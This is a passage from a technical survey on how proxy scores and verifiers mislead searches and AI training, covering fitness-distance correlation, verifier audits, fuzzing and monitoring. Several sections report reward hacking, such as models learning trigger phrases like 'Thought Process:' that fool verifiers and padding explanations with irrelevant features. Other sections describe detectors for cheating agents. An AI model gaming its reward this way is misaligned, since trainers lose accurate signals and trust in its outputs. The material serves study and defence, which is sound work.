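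In another problem, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that covers an n-by-n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one uncovered square in each row and column. They scored the program only on values of n that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found an optimal method for all perfect squares, but its results for other values were inconsistent. They don't describe this as cheating, and the program did what was required, since performance on other grids didn't affect the score.

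### Continuous scores and exact counts

A stricter score can also make the search harder. One of Georgiev and colleagues' problems was to arrange seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 so that each touches all the others. If they had scored arrangements by counting the pairs that touch, a pair that almost touched would have scored no better than a pair far apart. Almost any small movement would have left the count unchanged, as on the plateaus in satisfiability problems.

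Georgiev and colleagues scored each arrangement of cylinders using the distances between their axes. Two of these cylinders touch exactly when their axes are 2 apart, so the score adds up the square of the difference from 2 over all pairs. The score is zero only for a correct arrangement, and each pair's contribution falls when a small movement brings that pair closer to touching. AlphaEvolve reduced the score to about 10⁻²³ in two hours. The researchers report that continuous scores guided the search better in some cases, including this one.

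Because of rounding errors, the search may never bring a continuous score to exactly zero, so a score of 10⁻²³ still needs a proof that an exact arrangement exists nearby. Other mathematicians had already proved that seven such cylinders can touch. Rounding errors could also have given nearly parallel cylinders falsely low scores, so the evaluator required all contacts to occur inside a cube with sides of length 100. For eight cylinders, the search never got the score below 0.003, which suggests that no arrangement exists but doesn't prove it.

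Even an exact count of violations can lead a search to a near-solution when no solution exists. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to place 17 points so that no six of them form a convex hexagon, and scored each arrangement by the number of convex hexagons it contained. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement with only one. An earlier proof shows that 17 points always contain at least one convex hexagon if no three are in line, so this was the lowest possible score, and no arrangement could have solved the problem.

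### When errors in a verifier are tolerable

Several studies have found that training works well despite frequent verifier errors, while others have found that a small flaw ruins it. Gupta and Joshi argue that distinguishing random errors from systematic ones resolves most of this disagreement. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if its probability depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a particular word.

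Random errors weaken the reward signal but usually leave it pointing the right way. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, at random. A correct answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, a difference of 0.7 instead of 1. In general, the difference is

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected).

Subtracting the group's average removes the reward that correct and wrong answers have in common, so learning should be roughly J times as fast as normal. If J is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if J is negative, training favours wrong answers. Rad and colleagues found this pattern in experiments with code, although false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J.

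Training can tolerate many reward errors. In Lv's experiments, a Qwen model still rose from about 5% to 72% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 76% without errors. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than two points. But flipping them for only 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In Lv's experiments, a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the questions had flipped rewards, even though J was still 0.4. So J predicts the direction of learning better than it predicts the final result.

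A systematic error can do more damage at a much lower rate, because the model can learn to trigger it. Suppose honest attempts at a hard problem succeed 30% of the time, and 1% of the model's answers contain a phrase that always fools the verifier. Initially, the verifier accepts only 1.4% of wrong answers. If each round of training multiplies each method's share of answers by its average reward, then rescales the shares to total 100%, the odds of using the phrase grow 3.3-fold each round. After six rounds, the phrase appears in 93% of answers, unless honest attempts improve.

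Now suppose the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers at random. An answer that relies on the phrase earns 0.2 on average, while an honest attempt earns 0.44, so the phrase becomes less common. The verifier makes far more errors at the start, but training cannot produce more of them.

In controlled experiments, Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic tasks with a verifier that accepted wrong answers if the response used certain trigger words. When the trigger was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because it gave too little advantage over solving the problem. The damage depended on this advantage multiplied by how often the model used the trigger before training, so a trainer could in principle estimate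 the damage in advance.

Models also learn to use such triggers when nobody has planted them. In a study by Zhao, a language model served as the verifier and tended to accept answers that announced reasoning but gave none. After training, the model being checked produced only the words "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. In Li's experiments, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, and most of the resulting false positives were empty answers.

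Errors that are systematic but hard to exploit, such as those in Zhang's test suites, fall between these cases. The same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time, so these errors don't average out as random ones do. Yet they caused little measurable harm, probably because a model could not turn them into a general method. To judge how much harm a verifier's systematic errors will do, one therefore also has to know whether the model can trigger them often and whether doing so earns more reward than trying to solve the task.

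Tolerance for random errors is therefore a poor reason to trust a particular verifier. Researchers add random errors artificially, whereas a real verifier's gaps usually depend on what the answer contains. Gupta and Joshi's explanation accounts for most of the conflicting results, but it is based on a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies they reviewed that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

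Some Qwen models improve even when the reward contains no information. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. One possible reason is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could reconstruct the rest for more than half of the problems. Other researchers attribute the gains to details of the training method or to the model's existing ability, and the question remains open. Whatever the cause, a higher test score after training doesn't show that the reward tracked correctness.

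## How can one find out where a proxy stops tracking correctness?

A programmer can find out where a proxy stops tracking correctness by testing it on problems with known answers. If a problem is small enough, a program can list every candidate and plot its proxy score against its distance from the nearest correct candidate. Twenty yes-or-no variables give about a million candidates, which a computer can list in seconds. For larger problems, the programmer can choose a solution first, build the problem around it, and sample candidates at various distances from it.

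Results on test problems carry over only if those problems resemble the real ones. Small problems can be misleadingly easy. Solvers usually found the optimum on the 156-vertex graphs from Verma and colleagues, but never on the nine large ones. Planting a solution can also change a problem, and it makes some satisfiability formulas much easier for WalkSAT.

### Fitness-distance correlation

Researchers who study genetic algorithms call a candidate's score its *fitness*. Jones and Forrest (1995), in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, reduced the plot of score against distance to one number, the *fitness-distance correlation*:

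r = (covariance of score and distance) / (standard deviation of score × standard deviation of distance).

If higher scores are better, a score that guides the search well has an r near −1, because the score rises as the distance falls. For a violation count, where lower is better, r should be near +1.

The four-bit trap function, whose score improves towards 0000 although 1111 is correct, has an r of about +0.34. Over its 16 strings, the covariance is 0.375 and the standard deviations are 1.10 for the score and 1 for the distance. If we leave out 1111, each string's score is its distance minus one, so r is +1. Joining ten of these blocks into a 40-bit string doesn't change r, because the covariance and both variances become ten times as large.

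Galván-López, McDermott and colleagues, in *Defining Locality in Genetic Programming to Predict Performance*, summarise how Jones interpreted r. He classed a problem as misleading if r is at least 0.15, easy if r is at most −0.15, and difficult in between. He chose these thresholds by experiment and recommended looking at the scatter plot when r alone was not informative enough.

### Counterexamples

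In *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, Altenberg (1997) built a score whose fitness distance correlation (r) is almost zero but which a genetic algorithm can still optimise. The best string is all ones, and the score falls with the number of places where a 0 and a 1 are neighbours. That number is nearly the violation count of the chain of equal variables, for which the correlation is exactly 1/n, or 0.01 with 100 variables. Altenberg also adjusted the score so that the scatter plot showed no useful pattern.

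The genetic algorithm succeeds because of *crossover*, which joins the first part of one string to the last part of another. The strings 11110000 and 00001111 are each four bit changes away from 11111111, but crossing them over once can produce it. With 24 bits, all 200 runs found the best string, after testing about 0.3% of the search space on average. With 50 bits, 41% of runs found it, after testing about a billionth of the space. When Altenberg allowed only mutations, the search got stuck on strings like 11110000 and never found the best one.

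Hamming distance counts single-bit changes, which isn't how this algorithm moves. When Altenberg counted distance in crossovers, the correlation was clearly negative, which correctly predicted that the problem was easy. *Fitness Distance Correlation and Search Space Analysis for Permutation Based Problems* (Draskoczy, 2010) also counts distance in the search's own moves.

The measure can also make an easy problem look misleading. *Fitness distance correlation and Ridge functions* (Quick, Rayward-Smith and Smith, 1998) describes functions that should be highly misleading according to r, but a genetic algorithm and simple hill climbing each optimised every function tested.

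For example, suppose a 20-bit string scores one point for each zero, except that a string of k ones followed only by zeros scores 20 + k. The correct answer is all ones, which scores 40. Almost every string scores better the further it is from this answer, so r is above +0.99. But a search that always makes the best single-bit flip finds the answer in at most 40 steps. It first reaches either all zeros or another of the exceptional strings, then adds ones from left to right.

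The scatter plot doesn't show whether the exceptional strings form a path. For each k, we could give the score of 20 + k to a different string with k ones, chosen at random, and the plot would look the same. The exceptional strings would then no longer form a path, and the search would almost certainly get stuck. Quick and colleagues report the same difficulty, since most functions that share a ridge function's plot are not ridge functions and are not easy to optimise.

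An r near −1 or +1 is therefore a reason to look more closely at a proxy, but it can't substitute for a trial run of the proxy in the actual search.

### Correlation by region and by score

A single correlation for the whole search space can also hide two regions where the score behaves in opposite ways. Altenberg mentions a problem where the correlation is +1 in one half of the space and −1 in the other, giving 0 overall.

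The equation x² − 9x = 10, where x cannot be negative, is a smaller example. Over the 14 integers from −2 to 11, the correlation between the cost and the distance from the solution at x = 10 is 0.01. Between 5 and 10 the correlation is +0.97, so reducing the cost leads towards the solution, but between −1 and 4 it is −0.98, so reducing the cost leads away from it.

Usually nobody knows in advance where such regions are, but a programmer can always divide candidates into bands by score and record each band's average distance from a solution and the correlation within it. In the trap function, the average distance rises from 1 to 4 as the score rises from 0 to 3, then drops to 0 at a score of 4. Smith, Husbands and colleagues (2002) use a similar method in *Fitness Landscapes and Evolvability*, averaging statistics about the surroundings of solutions with equal scores.

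The proxy needs a separate check among the highest-scoring candidates because a search spends most of its time there. The forum post *Why the tails come apart* gives the example of baseball pitches. A ball's speed out of the pitcher's hand correlates strongly with its speed at the plate, but the fastest balls by one measure aren't the fastest by the other.

However, a weaker correlation within a narrow band of scores doesn't prove that the proxy has failed there. If score and closeness to a solution are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, the correlation among the top 1% of scores is only 0.54, because those scores are so similar. A correlation that changes sign, or an average distance to a solution that stops falling as the score improves, is better evidence of failure.

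A random sample contains very few candidates with the best proxy scores. In a satisfiability problem with 430 three-variable clauses, a random assignment breaks about 54 of them, so finding one that breaks only five would take an enormous sample. Singer and colleagues avoided this problem by recording the first near-solution that each WalkSAT run reached. The distances they measured from these near-solutions to the nearest solution describe the candidates that matter in practice, but only for WalkSAT.

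### Selection error and the sign of the gap

When an AI system produces the answers, a trainer can measure a verifier in a similar way before training starts. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) does this in a setting where a program can compute the true score exactly.

One study uses policies that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as sending an email. A policy is an ordered list of rules about ten features of the request, including the user's role, the login level and the destination. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can compute the decision for each. A language model then has to explain individual decisions in a few sentences.

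A set of features is a *sufficient reason* for a decision if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is *minimal* if no feature can be left out. Suppose a policy's only rule blocks requests to public websites from users who have not logged in. For a blocked request, the login level and the destination together are a minimal sufficient reason.

The true score combines precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason. *Recall* is the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation covers. The score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), with deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision.

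One of the proxies that Arunkumar and colleagues test is a *sufficiency* score, which measures how far the cited features settle the decision. It ignores irrelevant ones. Suppose the only minimal reason contains four of the ten features:

| Explanation cites | True score | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly these four | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two of the four | 0.67 | 0.50 (assumed) |
| All ten features | 0.57 | 1.00 |

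A verifier's *selection error* is the probability that it scores the worse of two answers higher when their true scores differ. A tie counts as half an error. In this example, the sufficiency score ranks the first two explanations correctly, ties the first and third, and ranks the second and third in the wrong order. Its selection error is therefore 1.5 out of 3, or 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

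The *signed gap* is the verifier's average score minus the true average, here about +0.09. A verifier is *optimistic* if the gap is positive and *pessimistic* if it is negative. Neither measure requires training a model. Arunkumar and colleagues computed both from prepared explanations of 60 decisions. Some explanations were faithful, and others were incomplete, padded with irrelevant features, or wrong.

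A verifier can have a high error rate but a low selection error. Deleting one rule from the verifier's copy of a policy changed the decision for 10.1% of all contexts, but the selection error was only 0.042, because the verifier still ranked most explanations correctly.

### Training with seven flawed verifiers

Arunkumar and colleagues then trained a model with four billion parameters for 150 steps using each of seven kinds of flawed verifier:

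- *Outcome-only* checks whether the explanation states the right decision.
- *Sufficiency* checks whether the cited features settle it.
- *Recall-only* omits precision from the true score.
- *Noise* randomly flips whether each feature counts as cited.
- *Coarse* can't distinguish between certain related features.
- *Stale* uses a policy with one rule missing.
- *Judge* uses another language model to identify the cited features.

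The model's true score was 0.731 at the start. For each verifier, the table gives the audit on the training policies and the model's final true score, measured on 96 decisions from policies outside the training set. Where the table lists two final scores, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
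| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Coarse | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

Arunkumar and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. One is *hacking*, which occurred with the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers, where the model learned to raise the verifier's score by citing more features. In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score was 0.940 at the end, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features, only three of them relevant, and got a perfect score from the verifier but a true score of 0.55.

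With the outcome-only verifier, 137 of the 150 training steps produced no update, because nearly every explanation stated the right decision and all the answers in a group usually got the same reward. Noise weakened the reward signal. Flipping 15% of features alters about 80% of explanations, because each explanation has ten features. The coarse, stale and judge verifiers were mostly harmless.

Selection error alone predicts much of the damage. The sufficiency verifier and the verifier with 15% noise had similar selection errors and led to similar final scores. A trainer can use the sign of the gap to tell whether the reported score will hide the damage. The sufficiency verifier gave excellent scores while the model got worse, whereas the noisy verifiers gave scores below the true ones.

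Arunkumar and colleagues also argue that optimistic verifiers do more damage. When they multiply the selection error by the share of steps that produced an update, damage rises 2.3 times as fast with this product for optimistic verifiers as for pessimistic ones. But this result depends on including that share. With selection error alone, the slopes are about 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones, so optimistic verifiers no longer have the steeper slope. The researchers also made the fit after these runs, so it doesn't test the prediction.

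The judge run was a better test of the audit. Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the model to hack the judge, but the audit showed few ranking errors and a negative gap, and the run ended level with the exact-verifier run. This result is encouraging for the audit, but it comes from only one run with one judge.

### What replicated

Arunkumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions, then repeated the experiment with different software, two base models and several training configurations. In all ten comparisons, training with the sufficiency verifier gave a lower true score than training with the exact one, and the difference was more than two standard errors in seven of them. The model also cited more features each time, and the other three outcomes recurred.

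The size of the damage did not replicate. With the sufficiency verifier, it averaged 0.218 in the original runs but was only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. Arunkumar and colleagues ruled out three technical explanations but could not find the cause. They did find that training the starting model more before the experiment could turn a negligible effect into a clear one, raising the damage for one model from 0.017 to 0.087.

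The new runs better support the difference between optimistic and pessimistic verifiers. In the closest comparison, sufficiency led to a loss of 0.083 and recall-only to a loss of 0.122, while 15% noise, which had a similar selection error, led to a loss of 0.018. The ratio between the two fitted slopes was 3.2, but its confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

The audit gave similar results on 14 real public policies. The outcome-only verifier was again close to guessing, and the sufficiency verifier was again optimistic. Training on those policies couldn't test the predictions because the task was too easy and more than half of the steps produced no update even with the exact verifier.

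An audit can find only the failures that its test answers contain. If none of the prepared explanations had listed irrelevant features, the sufficiency verifier would have looked much better. Most tasks have no exact score to compare with, so the trainer needs human judgements or a stricter verifier, and these have errors too.

### Fuzzing a verifier

*Fuzzing* means testing a program on many generated inputs to find ones it handles wrongly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to verifiers. The fuzzer starts from a task with a known answer and generates wrong answers by making typical changes, such as contradicting the final result or printing the expected output instead of computing it. It then runs a permissive and a strict verifier on each answer. Any answer that only the permissive verifier accepts is a possible loophole for a person to inspect.

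Ray's permissive verifiers accepted 83% of wrong maths answers, 87% of wrong tool calls (structured requests from a model to another program) and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none. Ray deliberately put bugs in the permissive verifiers, so these rates don't show how common such bugs are in practice.

The comparison is more useful for finding out which extra checks matter. In one series of maths verifiers, requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 83% to 23%. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no difference, and a tighter numerical tolerance then reduced the share to zero. For programs, ignoring printed output reduced the share of wrong programs accepted from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests reduced it to zero.

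Ray also tested existing open-source tools. The maths verifier math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the task requires. Another tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A low false-positive rate is therefore informative only if the verifier processed the answers.

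Comparing two verifiers can't reveal an error they share, which is also a limit of the renaming test for the train puzzles.

### What a clean sample proves

A verifier that rejects every wrong answer in a sample may still accept others. If it accepts a share p of wrong answers, the chance that it rejects all n in an independent sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is below 5% once p is greater than about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. If the verifier rejects all n, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n.

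In Ray's tests, one existing maths verifier accepted none of 60 wrong answers, and a strict code verifier accepted none of 16 wrong programs. If these had been random samples, the upper limits on the rate of accepting wrong answers would be 5% and about 19%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require testing 3,000 wrong answers with none accepted. But Ray generated the answers from a list of known kinds of mistake, so these limits don't apply to the wrong answers that a model would produce.

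The 3/n limit also stops applying once search or training changes which answers appear. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that always fools the verifier. A random sample of 3,000 answers has a 74% chance of including none with the phrase. But if training multiplies the odds of using the phrase by 3.3 each round, as in the earlier example, about 60% of answers contain it after eight rounds.

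In Ray's experiments, 51% to 89% of the initial test cases, depending on the type of task, passed the permissive verifier but failed the strict one. The program then kept those cases and made new variations of them. After one round, the share was 100% for all three types of task.

Proving soundness requires either checking every possible answer or giving an argument that covers them all. Arunkumar and colleagues could check their method for computing reasons against a full enumeration because there were only 124,416 contexts. The proof that a Sudoku violation count is sound covers all grids without listing them.

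### A second check during the run

Because testing beforehand can't rule out new failures, a programmer also has to monitor the search or training while it runs. The usual method is to sample answers at regular intervals, score them with an independent check that takes more time or compute, and plot the average score from that check alongside the average proxy score. In AlphaEvolve, for example, an evaluator that tests a condition at selected points could retest the best candidates at many more points.

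A constant difference between the two curves may be harmless. In the experiments with the stale policy, the verifier's score ended more than 0.3 below the true score, yet the model improved as much as it did with the exact verifier. The warning sign is a proxy score that keeps rising while the independent score levels off or falls.

Small samples can easily miss the point where a proxy stops tracking correctness. Every 25 training steps, Arunkumar and colleagues tested the model on only eight decisions from policies outside the training set. Their final test used 96 decisions and had a standard error of about 0.02, which implies about 0.07 for a sample of eight, so the fall from 0.731 to 0.667 would have been hard to see in one such sample. If the independent check gives only a pass or fail, and about 70% of answers pass, it takes about 400 answers at each of the two points compared for a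 fall of that size to equal two standard errors.

An overall average can also hide a problem. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real policies, the model that had learned to pad its explanations got the highest combined score, 0.779, although the differences between models were within the margin of error. Its recall was 0.965, but its precision was only 0.702. Plotting precision and recall separately or counting the cited features would have revealed the padding. Tracking the length of the explanations would have missed it, because the explanations got shorter during training.

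A cheap detector can help choose which answers to send to the expensive check. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small model to recognise cheating in records of AI agents working at a command line. When they set it to flag 5% of honest runs, it caught 83% of the cheating ones, compared with 71% for a large language model on similar records. They estimate that the small model costs roughly 10,000 times less per run than the large one.

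If 1% of runs involve cheating, this detector would flag about 6% of all runs, and only one in seven of the flagged runs would involve cheating. It is therefore better for choosing runs to review than for deciding which ones are honest.

The detector also relied heavily on what the agents wrote about their reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues removed that text, the detector caught only 9% of the cheating runs at the same false-alarm rate. A version trained without the text caught 23%. The cheating agents in this dataset were instructed to cheat, so the results may not apply to agents that discover a loophole on their own.

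A second check works as a monitor only if it makes different mistakes from the proxy. Language-model judges, for example, found far fewer errors than human experts did in the study by Rao and colleagues. A second check stops being independent if its score becomes part of the reward, because training can then exploit its errors too.

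## How can a search use a partial proxy without being misled?

A check that plays no part in the score can be used to decide which answer the search returns, as well as to monitor the search. The search then uses the proxy only to choose which candidates to try next, and accepts a candidate only if it passes a separate, complete test. An unsound proxy can't cause a wrong answer, because a wrong candidate fails the test even if its proxy score is perfect.

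Testing an answer for correctness before accepting it keeps the search from returning a wrong one, but doesn't guide the search toward a right one, so it may still find nothing. If the Sudoku program that reaches all Latin squares equally often also tested the boxes, it would never return an invalid grid, but only about one in 828,000 of the grids with a perfect score would pass.

### Guidance and acceptance

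The Market Split program by Verma and colleagues separates listing candidate solutions from checking them. The candidates are whole-number solutions, and a correct one contains only zeros and ones. Both 0 and 1 are ½ away from ½, so with n variables, a correct solution's squared distance from the point with ½ everywhere is n/4. Any other whole number is at least 1½ away from ½, so a wrong solution's squared distance is at least n/4 + 2. A threshold of n/4 + 1 therefore distinguishes correct solutions from wrong ones.

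The program uses this threshold to abandon unpromising partial choices early. Because computers round numbers, it then rebuilds each candidate that passes and checks every entry and equation exactly before returning it. With ten random seeds and 24 hours per run, it solved 130 to 133 of the 156 benchmark problems each time. It never solved any of the eight 140-variable problems with the larger coefficients. For those problems, the exact check prevents wrong answers but can't find solutions or show that none exist.

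*Selecting the 7th Smallest of 16 Elements Takes Exactly 28 Comparisons* (2026) uses the same separation in a mathematical proof. The search only had to produce certificates, so the proof doesn't depend on how the search ranked possible comparisons. One ranking put an optimal comparison first in about 96% of small problems, yet a depth-first search using it failed to find a 26-comparison method for the 7th smallest of 15 elements. With a 96% success rate per choice and independent errors, the chance of making 26 correct choices in a row would be only 35%. A depth-first search can also spend a very long time exploring one early mistake. The researchers therefore used a search that switches away from a choice before completely ruling it out if an alternative would take less work.

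When an AI system writes the search program, it must also be unable to change the acceptance test. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) let AlphaEvolve rewrite the code that proposes candidates, but not the code that checks them. Some requirements were mandatory, and partial credit ranked only the programs that met them. Bérczi reports that without a graded score, such searches tend to stagnate or exploit loopholes.

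The checking code also relabelled each problem at random several times and typically used the lowest score. A program that scores 1 on three versions and 0.2 on a fourth gets 0.2, so it gains little from relying on particular labels. But the test problems were finite in number, and a program that solves all of them may fail on others, so Bérczi presents the results as conjectures.

### Constraints that no move can break

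Flener and Pearson (2014), in *Propagators and Violation Functions for Geometric and Workload Constraints*, call a constraint *implicit* if the moves can't break it, so the score can leave it out. For example, swapping digits only within rows that already contain each digit once reduces the candidates for an empty Sudoku from 2.0 × 10⁷⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁵⁰.

This method needs a starting candidate that obeys the implicit constraints, which can be hard to find. It can also keep the search from reaching better answers. In the electricity network from Scheidler and colleagues, five load points lie on a ring, and one switch must be open to prevent a closed loop. Opening switch 6 gives a valid plan that costs 7 units, but the best plan opens switch 4 instead and costs 4. Opening switch 4 before closing switch 6 leaves the load point between them without power, while closing switch 6 first creates a forbidden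 loop. A search that changes one switch at a time and never accepts an invalid plan therefore can't get from one plan to the other.

A move that exchanges the two switches solves this problem. Scheidler and colleagues also let the search pass through invalid plans, since their ranking places these below every valid one. The ranking orders plans but doesn't measure how much worse an overloaded line is than a voltage that is too high, and simulated annealing needs that number to decide how often to accept a worse plan. Late acceptance hill climbing needs only the order, because it accepts a new plan if it ranks above the plan the search held a fixed number of steps earlier.

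### Raising the weight of broken constraints

Constraint weighting helps a search leave plateaus and local minima. Every constraint starts with a weight, usually 1. The search flips a variable if the total weight of the broken constraints doing so repairs exceeds the total weight of the satisfied constraints it breaks. If no flip qualifies, the search raises the weights of the currently broken constraints.

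The chain of equal variables shows how this works. With three variables, the constraints are x₁ = 1, x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₃, and the search starts from 000:

| Assignment | Broken constraint | Its weight | Gain of best flip | Loss of best flip | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Raise the weight |
| 000 | x₁ = 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Flip x₁ |
| 100 | x₁ = x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | Raise the weight |
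| 100 | x₁ = x₂ | 2 | 2 | 1 | Flip x₂ |
| 110 | x₂ = x₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 | Flip x₃ |

The raised weights discourage undoing an earlier flip, so the search moves steadily towards 111. With 100 variables, it needs 100 flips and 99 weight increases. A random walk on the same plateau needs 10,000 steps on average.

The weighted total is useful for choosing a move, but it no longer measures the quality of an answer. This matters in *MaxSAT*, where some clauses must hold and others may fail with a penalty. *Enhancing Local Search for MaxSAT with Deep Differentiation Clause Weighting* (2025) describes solvers that give each clause two weights, the original and one that changes during the search. They calculate an answer's penalty from the original weights and use the changing ones to choose which variable to flip. They reset the changing weights when the search restarts.

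Weighting can push a search out of a local minimum without directing it toward a solution. In the planted XORSAT problems, a weight of 3 on a single broken equation is enough to force a flip, but that flip breaks two other equations. NuMVC, which similarly weights a graph's edges, was among the best solvers on the graphs from Verma and colleagues but never found an optimum.

### Restarts and even budgets

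Restarting helps when a reasonable share of starting points lead to a solution. For the equation x² − 9x = 10, seven of the 14 starting points from −2 to 11 do, so a search that restarts at random needs two runs on average. For the trap function with ten four-bit blocks, only about 9 in a million starting points lead to a solution under steepest ascent, so the search needs about 113,000 runs on average. With 20 blocks, it would need about 13 billion.

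Munera and colleagues ran many independent searches from different random starts on separate processors and stopped them all when one found a solution. On all four test problems, the speed-up was nearly proportional to the number of processors. Running the searches in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work.

A full restart also discards everything the search has found. Scheidler and colleagues tried an alternative that makes four random changes to the best plan so far and climbs again from there. This did about as well as full restarts on one of their two test networks, but a third method did best on the other, so they found no method that was clearly best.

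If a programmer doesn't know which of several proxies or starting points is misleading, the program can divide its time equally among them. With k alternatives, this takes at most k times as long as running the best one alone. A program that puts all its time into the alternative with the best early score may never finish.

*Fast, training-free simplification of spinor-helicity amplitudes* (2026) gives an example from particle physics, where a search tries to shorten formulas by reducing the number of bracketed terms. On one formula, a search that ranked candidates by their count after factoring failed to reach its target after four billion moves, while a search that ranked them by the plain count reached it in 11 million. The target was itself a plain count, which probably helped the second search. Under the same limited budget, however, ranking by the factored count solved slightly more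 cases overall. Alternating between the two searches would have solved the difficult case in about 22 million moves, but the paper didn't test this.

The final Market Split program also spreads its time across many bases. Each of two processes starts with one basis and doubles the number in each round, up to 12. It also doubles the work allowed per search and resumes unfinished searches where they stopped. Over five seeds, this version solved an average of 131.6 of the 156 problems, compared with 128.6 when each process had only one basis. The benefit is modest, and Verma and colleagues developed the program on the same problems they tested it on.

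Spreading the evaluation budget across more branches may also leave a search less opportunity to find loopholes. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an AI research system that develops solutions in parallel branches. Allowing more evaluations at each step led to more solutions that violated the task's specification. Wider searches with fewer evaluations per step had fewer violations, even though they explored more steps in total. Each configuration had one run, so this evidence is only suggestive.

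### Novelty search

*Novelty search*, introduced by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, does not score candidates by closeness to the goal. In their main experiment, a genetic algorithm evolves small neural networks that steer a robot through a maze. Scoring networks by the robot's final distance from the goal can mislead the search, because some dead ends lie close to the goal. A robot in one of these dead ends scores well, even though it must first move further from the goal to reach the correct route.

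Novelty search describes each robot by where it finishes. A robot's score is the average distance from its finishing position to the k nearest finishing positions among the current robots and an archive of earlier novel ones. If k is 3 and the nearest positions are 1, 2 and 3 metres away, the score is 2. Once many robots have finished in the same dead end, another robot that finishes there scores low, so the search favours robots that go elsewhere. A separate test checks whether any robot has reached the goal.

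Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search reached the goal of their easier maze in significantly fewer evaluations than search by distance. On their harder maze, novelty search nearly always succeeded, while search by distance almost always failed. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) reports a similar pattern over 50 runs per maze. Search by distance solved the medium maze every time but took about twice as long as novelty search. It never solved either of the two harder mazes. Novelty search solved the hardest maze in 14 of 50 runs, and a variant called Sugar Search solved it in 24.

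These results depend on a useful description of the robot's behaviour. Many different neural networks send the robot to the same place, and the walls limit where it can finish, so there are relatively few new behaviours to find. Novelty search loses this advantage if every candidate counts as a different behaviour. A search for one 40-bit string has about 10¹² candidates, and a string's being unlike the others is no evidence that it is correct. Random variation alone isn't enough either. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), neither random search nor search by distance solved the most deceptive maze in 100 runs.

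### Deduction instead of a score

*Constraint propagation* removes values that can't be part of a solution, so some problems don't need a violation count. In an example from Flener and Pearson, three variables x, y and z must all differ. Both x and y can be 1 or 3, and z can be 1, 2, 3 or 4. Since x and y must differ, they take both 1 and 3, which leaves only 2 or 4 for z. This cuts the candidates from 16 to 8 without scoring any of them, and 4 of the remaining 8 are solutions.

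If all three variables could take only the values 1 and 2, propagation would show that there is no solution, which local search can't do however long it runs. Propagation also solves the chain of 100 variables immediately, because x₁ = 1 forces x₂ = 1, which forces x₃ = 1, and so on.

Propagation adds work at each step and often still leaves an exponential search to do afterwards. A *propagator*, the procedure that removes values for one constraint, usually considers only the variables in that constraint, so the solver may still have to guess and backtrack. Propagators that do less computation remove fewer values. In the example, one that tests only the smallest and largest values of each variable would leave z with 2, 3 and 4, giving 12 candidates instead of 8.

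Algebraic methods can solve some problems without guessing or scoring, as Gaussian elimination does for planted XORSAT. They work only when the constraints have the right structure and the program detects it.

### Training only on rejected answers

AI training may lack a complete test for accepting answers. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) study partial checks they call *one-sided*, which can be trusted when they reject an answer but not when they accept one.

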